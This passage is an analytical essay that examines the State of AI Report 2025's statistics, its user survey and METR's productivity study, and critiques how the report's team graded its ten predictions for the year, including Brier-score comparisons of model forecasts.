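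The deck also includes larger sums. Neodata gives the average AI contract as $39,000 at first and $530,000 two years later, and Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) forecast that it would pass $1 million in 2026. A few very large contracts can inflate an average, so the typical customer may have paid far less.

### Revenue and the cost of computing

The deck's total of about $18.5 billion in revenue covers 16 AI companies and is *annualised*, which usually means the latest month multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, the annualised figure is higher than the past year's revenue, and it will match the coming year's only if customers stay. Revenue also doesn't measure profit, and a list of prominent companies leaves out those that failed. Still, the growth Benaich described continued. In the 2026 edition, he put the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone at $105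 billion by late summer, up from about $30 billion at the start of the year.

Another much-quoted figure was the "$5 million" that DeepSeek supposedly spent on its model. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Nvidia lost more market value in a day than any company in US history had before, because investors feared that AI would need far fewer chips. DeepSeek had calculated a cost of $5.6 million by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That figure covered the final training run of V3, the model from which it made R1. It excluded earlier research and experiments, and the cost of building a lab that can train such a model.

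Air Street Press called the panic "overblown" and argued that cheaper training would increase demand for chips because labs would do more training. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal. Spending on data centres has grown enormously since then, as the argument implies. But companies had other reasons to spend, such as the growth in paying customers, so this doesn't prove that lower costs caused the increase.

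Stargate's 10 gigawatts were a plan when the deck appeared. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated in April 2026 that 0.6 gigawatts, or 6% of the announced total, were operating, all at Abilene in Texas. Six more US sites were under construction, and Epoch AI projected more than 9 gigawatts by 2029. The project may therefore come close to its target if power shortages, financing problems or local opposition don't delay it.

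The deck also includes estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper. According to Air Street Press, capability per dollar doubled every 3.4 months for Google's models and every 5.8 months for OpenAI's. Over a year, those rates compound to gains of about 11.5-fold for Google and 4-fold for OpenAI. Dubach, summarising the same deck, gave a doubling time of six to eight months, which is a gain of 2.8-fold to 4-fold a year.

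These rates are hard to interpret because it isn't clear what twice the capability means. A model that scores 80 on a test isn't obviously twice as capable as one that scores 40. The 2026 edition has a better measure from Epoch AI, the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score. Across five benchmarks, this cost has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the same score becomes roughly 13 times cheaper in a year (1/0.53^4), which is close to the deck's rate for Google. Customers' bills may not fall nearly as fast, since people tend to move to newer models and give them longer tasks.

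### The practitioner survey

Air Street surveyed users for the first time between July and September 2025, and 1,183 people responded. Over 90% were highly educated professionals, from start-ups, public companies and universities in the United States, Britain and the EU, according to Outlook Business' *More than 95% Working Professionals in US, UK & EU Use AI*. About 95% used AI at work or at home, 76% paid for at least one service themselves, and 92% reported higher productivity.

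As its title shows, the Indian magazine applied the first result to working professionals in general. Dubach objected to this reading. He wrote that it was "obvious" that 95% of professionals don't use AI, and at first he also complained that the survey was small. He corrected the complaint about size a few days later. With 1,183 randomly chosen people, a result of 95% would have a margin of error of only about 1.2 percentage points. But the respondents chose to take part rather than being randomly selected, and people who use AI have more reason to answer questions about it.

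Suppose 66 out of every 100 professionals use AI, and users are ten times as likely as non-users to respond to the survey. If 10% of users and 1% of non-users respond, 10,000 professionals yield 660 responses from users and 34 from non-users, so users make up 95% of responses. A larger sample would reduce chance error but not this bias. The figure for paying users could be distorted even more. If people who pay were ten times as likely to respond as people who don't, a true rate of 24% would appear as 76%. Nobody knows the real difference in response rates, so these calculations can't correct the survey's results.

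Benaich also conceded in the later web version that the survey did not provide "the result of a controlled productivity experiment". Even a perfect sample would not remove that limit, because people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. In early 2025, METR ran a controlled experiment in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards they believed that it had cut their time by 20%.

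The experiment was small, and the AI tools of early 2025 were much weaker than those of late 2026, so its result is a poor guide to how AI affects programmers now. It does show that a group of programmers can report that AI made them faster when it actually slowed them down. The 92% in Air Street's survey is good evidence that its respondents found AI useful, but weak evidence of how much more work they got done.

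## The ten predictions and how they turned out

The State of AI Report 2025 closes with ten predictions for the following twelve months. Readers can check these against outcomes, unlike the survey's productivity answers. Each October, Benaich's team grades the previous year's predictions and publishes a one-line reason for each grade.

A *hit* is a prediction that came true in full. A *partial* was right about the direction but failed a specific condition, perhaps because the event was smaller than predicted or because someone else brought it about. Everything else is a *miss*. The team calculates two success rates, one that counts only hits and one that gives half credit for partials. Because the team grades its own predictions, the State of AI Report's page on its accuracy advises readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion".

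### The grades for 2024

The team's public scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, rates five of the ten predictions from 2024 as hits, two as partials and three as misses. One hit was the prediction that an open-source alternative to OpenAI's o1 would surpass it on a range of reasoning tests. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and o1 scored 79.2%, according to State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*. That lead amounts to less than a fifth of one question, so the two models were effectively level. Still, an open model had caught up with the best closed one, which is most of what the team had predicted.

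One of the failed predictions was that investment in humanoid robots would trail off as companies struggled to find customers. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion.

Air Street Press claimed a score of five out of ten. In *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the grades "tough but fair" and quoted the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who would have accepted a score of seven or eight.

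The team was more lenient the year before. In 2023 it had predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running models. According to the scorecard, the team broadened this to "acquires or builds" in the 2024 deck, and the prediction counts as a hit partly because big cloud companies were designing their own chips. Yet the team promises on its accuracy page that it never edits a prediction's wording after publication.

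### The grades for 2025

The next grades came out on 8 October 2026, when Benaich (2026) published *The State of AI Report 2026*.

| Prediction from October 2025 | Grade | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents complete over 5% of a major retailer's online sales, and AI agent advertising reaches $5 billion | Miss | The founder of Instinct reported about $1 billion in yearly transactions, but the team found no proof of either threshold |
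| A major AI lab returns to open-sourcing frontier models to win over the US administration | Hit | Poolside and NVIDIA released open weights, Reflection committed to doing so, and major labs backed US advocacy for open weights |
| Open-ended agents make a meaningful scientific discovery, from hypothesis through experiment and iteration to paper | Partial | Edison Scientific, Zhejiang University's Qiushi Engine and Google's Co-Scientist reported discoveries, without broad agreement on their significance |
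| A deepfake or agent-driven cyberattack triggers the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN | Partial | AI risks reached the UN Security Council on 23 September, but the team found no emergency debate triggered by an attack |
| A video game that AI generates in real time becomes the year's most-watched title on the streaming site Twitch | Miss | None of the top five titles up to 1 September was such a game |
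| "AI neutrality" becomes a foreign policy doctrine as some countries cannot or fail to develop sovereign AI | Miss | Neutral AI hubs attracted discussion, but the team found no new doctrine that resulted from failed sovereign AI |
| A film made with significant use of AI wins major audience praise and sparks a backlash | Partial | The short *Thanksgiving Day* won a public vote, and the cinema chain AMC then declined to show it after a backlash, but broad acclaim remained unproven |
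| A Chinese lab overtakes the US labs on a major leaderboard | Hit | Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's WebDev board in July |
| Opposition to data centres sweeps the US and sways certain midterm or governors' elections in 2026 | Partial | It became a campaign issue and critics won primaries, but the November vote was still to come |
| Trump issues an executive order to ban state AI laws, and the Supreme Court finds it unconstitutional | Partial | Trump's December order used lawsuits and funding pressure, and the team found no matching Supreme Court ruling |

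Of the ten 2025 predictions, two were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses. The 20% full-hit rate is the lowest of any year. Counting each partial hit as half raises the score to 45%, just above the 44% for 2018. Across all 69 predictions graded since 2018, the full-hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

Of the 59 earlier predictions, 53% were full hits. If each of the ten new ones had independently had the same chance of success, the probability of two or fewer full hits would have been only about 4%. So the 2025 predictions were probably harder than usual, or the team judged them less well.

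### Whether the two hits deserve the grade

Before the grading, the team had published essays explaining what would count as a hit. Several grades are more generous than those essays.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led a leaderboard that ranks models only on web development. The standard in the essay on China's chances was a lead in broad capability that lasted through routine updates, not a "narrow subtask win". In October 2026, Benaich wrote that Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index and Google led Arena's ranking of preferred answers.

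The original prediction is looser: it requires only "a major leaderboard", with Arena and Artificial Analysis as examples, and sets no minimum time at the top. Mowshowitz noticed this in 2025 and allowed for a brief lead on some other board. Counting the prediction as a hit is defensible under the original wording, but it is weak evidence that a Chinese lab had overtaken the American ones.

Scoring the open-source prediction as a hit is harder to defend. State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* required a major frontier lab to release, or commit to releasing, a model at or near the frontier and explicitly present the decision as good for US competitiveness or policy. Poolside and Reflection are start-ups, and NVIDIA is mainly a chipmaker. None is among the three labs Benaich places at the frontier, which are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

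Reflection didn't "lean back" into openness either, since it was already calling itself America's open frontier lab when it raised $2 billion in October 2025. The stated reason also includes no evidence that any of the three companies released or promised models to please the administration. The major labs' support for open weights comes closest to the political part of the prediction, but supporting a policy is different from releasing a frontier model. The team's definition of a partial includes "the right trend through the wrong actor", which describes this case well.

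### Scientific discovery and the mathematics of 2026

The science prediction was graded partial, and the stated reason is that people disagreed about the significance of the discoveries. That reason doesn't apply to the year's mathematics, such as the OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's conjecture, which settled a question open for 80 years.

State of AI Report's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* gives a better reason for the "partial" grade. It required the AI system to drive the work from hypothesis to paper, though a person could choose the broad field. Its example of a near miss was AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting since 1969. People had chosen the problem, written the program that scored the attempts, and decided that the result mattered. The question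 that OpenAI's model answered also came from a person, Erdős.

This is a demanding standard, because human mathematicians also spend much of their time on other people's problems and still get credit for the discovery. The prediction doesn't mention choosing the question. It lists a hypothesis, an experiment, iteration and a paper, and a search for a counterexample could fit that list. The model starts from the hypothesis that the conjecture is false, tries constructions, revises them and writes up the one that works. On that reading, there is a good case for counting the mathematics as a hit. But a proof involves no experiment in the laboratory sense, and the prediction specified "open-ended" agents, which suggests more freedom than answering a set question. A partial is therefore reasonable, but for these reasons rather than the one on the scorecard.

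### The UN debate and the film

The partial credit for a UN or NATO debate is too generous. State of AI Report's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* requires an urgent session in response to a specific attack and excludes scheduled debates. The Security Council had already held a high-level debate on AI in September 2025, before the prediction came out, so another discussion a year later does little to support the prediction.

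There were many attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 targets, with the model carrying out 80 to 90% of the operation. American legislators wrote letters and agencies held briefings, but neither organisation held an emergency session in response.

The film prediction came closer. State of AI Report's *The Next AI Backlash Will Be Cultural* required both real audience praise and a meaningful backlash over the same work. *Thanksgiving Day* clearly drew a backlash. A public vote shows that it also had admirers, but festival voters may be few and already interested in AI film.

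### Data centres and the November elections

The team graded the data-centre prediction "partial" in October 2026, nearly four weeks before the 3 November elections it concerned. The scorecard still shows that grade and includes no assessment of the election results, so whether the issue decided any race remains open.

The opposition itself is well documented. In a Gallup survey that March, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear plant. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted at least 45 projects, worth nearly $68 billion, that local opposition had blocked or delayed in the second quarter. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* lists the prediction among the team's successes but acknowledges the partial grade. It also mentions that Georgia's candidates for governor and attorney general faced debate questions about their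 links to data-centre projects.

Showing that an issue changed a result is much harder. According to State of AI Report's *AI Infrastructure Is Becoming Local Politics*, two Democrats unseated Georgia utility regulators in 2025 with more than 62% of the vote, after campaigns about power bills and data centres. With a margin that large, they might have won without the data centre issue. A close race would be a stronger case if the candidates disagreed about data centres and polls showed voters switching over the issue. If both candidates promise to make data centres pay for their own power, the issue may not decide the winner even if voters care a great deal about it.

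The team's test for this prediction was easier to meet than the prediction itself. The prediction is that opposition "sways" elections, but under the essay's test, a campaign advertisement or a debate would count as evidence that a project had "materially shaped" a race.

### The order against state AI laws

Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. It tells federal agencies to begin legal challenges to state AI laws that the administration considers "onerous" or possibly unconstitutional, as Jon Bateman explained for the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Justice Department set up a task force for these lawsuits in January 2026. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade judges to rule against these laws.

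The lawsuits were to rely mainly on the "dormant commerce clause", according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Under this doctrine, a state may not unduly burden trade with other states, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had made this argument that September. The order also puts states' federal grants at risk, including money for broadband.

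When the team graded the prediction, it had found no Supreme Court decision against the order. State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* had said that lower-court rulings against the order might justify a partial, but that if the lawsuits never reached the Supreme Court in time, "the miss is ours". The scorecard gives a partial without citing any lower-court ruling. The order doesn't quite match the first half of the prediction either, since it challenges state laws without banning them. A later Supreme Court decision would settle whether the order is lawful, but it would come too late for a twelve-month prediction.

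If the team had applied its essays strictly, the UN and executive-order predictions would have been misses and both hits would have been partials. That would have left no hits, five partials and five misses, or 25% with half credit for partials. Judging the leaderboard prediction by its original wording would restore one hit.

### Two conditions in one prediction

Most of the ten predictions, including four of the five rated partial, combine two conditions, such as an event and its consequence. If two conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance, both come true only 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). If the first makes the second 80% likely, the chance of both is still only 40%.

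The shopping prediction had two hard conditions. Software that lets agents complete purchases spread quickly in late 2025, and the software company Salesforce estimated that AI influenced about 20% of online holiday sales that year. But that figure includes shoppers who asked a chatbot for gift ideas and then bought the gifts themselves. Far fewer let an agent complete the purchase, and EMARKETER's *Retailers hold AI commerce advantage over ChatGPT* (2026) reports that adoption was slower than expected. The advertising condition was also hard to check because, as State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* acknowledges, nobody publishes a regular count of spending on agent advertising.

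Benaich defends keeping both parts of such predictions because the scorecard then tests the actual claim and not a loose theme. That is a good reason to refuse a hit when only one part comes true, but half credit weakens the test. Suppose a prediction joins an 80% likely event to an independent one with a 10% chance. Both happen only 8% of the time, but if either event alone earns half credit, the prediction's average score is 0.45. A forecaster could therefore match the team's 45% for 2025 with predictions that rarely come true in full.

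The same distinction explains why readers disagreed about how bold the predictions were. The Batch, in *The Year AI Went Industrial*, wrote that they "mostly seem like matters of course", and gave agent shopping, an AI-made film and data-centre politics as examples. None of those three predictions came true. The general trends were easy to foresee, but the predictions added thresholds and consequences. Mowshowitz called the predictions "aggressive" and reported an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro that about 3.1 would come true, which was much closer to the result.

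### What the success rate can measure

The team argues that a coin toss is the wrong comparison for its record. According to the accuracy page, most of its predictions concern unlikely events, and "predicting that nothing unusual happens would score well and say nothing". This argument is fair for a prediction about the most-watched game on Twitch. But some of the team's correct predictions were that little would change, such as that NVIDIA's rivals would make no dent in its position in 2025 and that global AI governance would make limited progress in 2024.

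The team also argues that its misses are more often early than wrong. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become part of the trade war between America and China. It recorded a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips had become central to export controls. The team still counts late successes as misses, which is right because a prediction without a deadline has unlimited time to come true.

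The larger problem is that the team gives no probabilities for its predictions. A 48% success rate would be impressive if each event had a 20% chance of happening, but poor if each had a 70% chance. Without probabilities, nobody can check the team's *calibration*, which is whether events it rates at 30% happen about 30% of the time. Nor can anyone properly measure its *skill*, which is how far it beats a simple alternative, such as always giving the historical average.

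In October 2025, Mowshowitz published probabilities from GPT-5 Pro and Anthropic's Sonnet for the same ten predictions. The Brier score averages the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and giving every prediction 50% would score 0.25. If only full hits count as having happened, GPT-5 Pro scores 0.16 and Sonnet 0.13. Giving every prediction 53%, the team's earlier hit rate, would score 0.27. Ten predictions are too few to rank the two models, and the scores depend heavily on the disputed hit for open-source models. Without it, GPT-5 Pro would score 0.11 and Sonnet 0.08.

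The AI Digest surveyed people for numerical forecasts of AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analysed the results. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the typical forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on public interest in AI. Readers can see the direction and size of the error in a numerical forecast, but not in a prediction graded only as a "miss".

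The 2026 edition has nine new predictions, again without probabilities. Some should be easy to grade, such as whether Visa or Mastercard adopts a rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents. Another consists only of the words "AGI 2027". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, but the term has no agreed definition and the team doesn't give one.

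In the Korean commentary *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) argues that this makes the prediction impossible to grade. He contrasts the prediction with an expert survey that defined AGI as outperforming the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The experts' median date was 2050. Under a loose enough definition, someone could claim that AGI has already arrived, so Benaich's team will have to choose a definition in 2027, when it already knows what AI can do.
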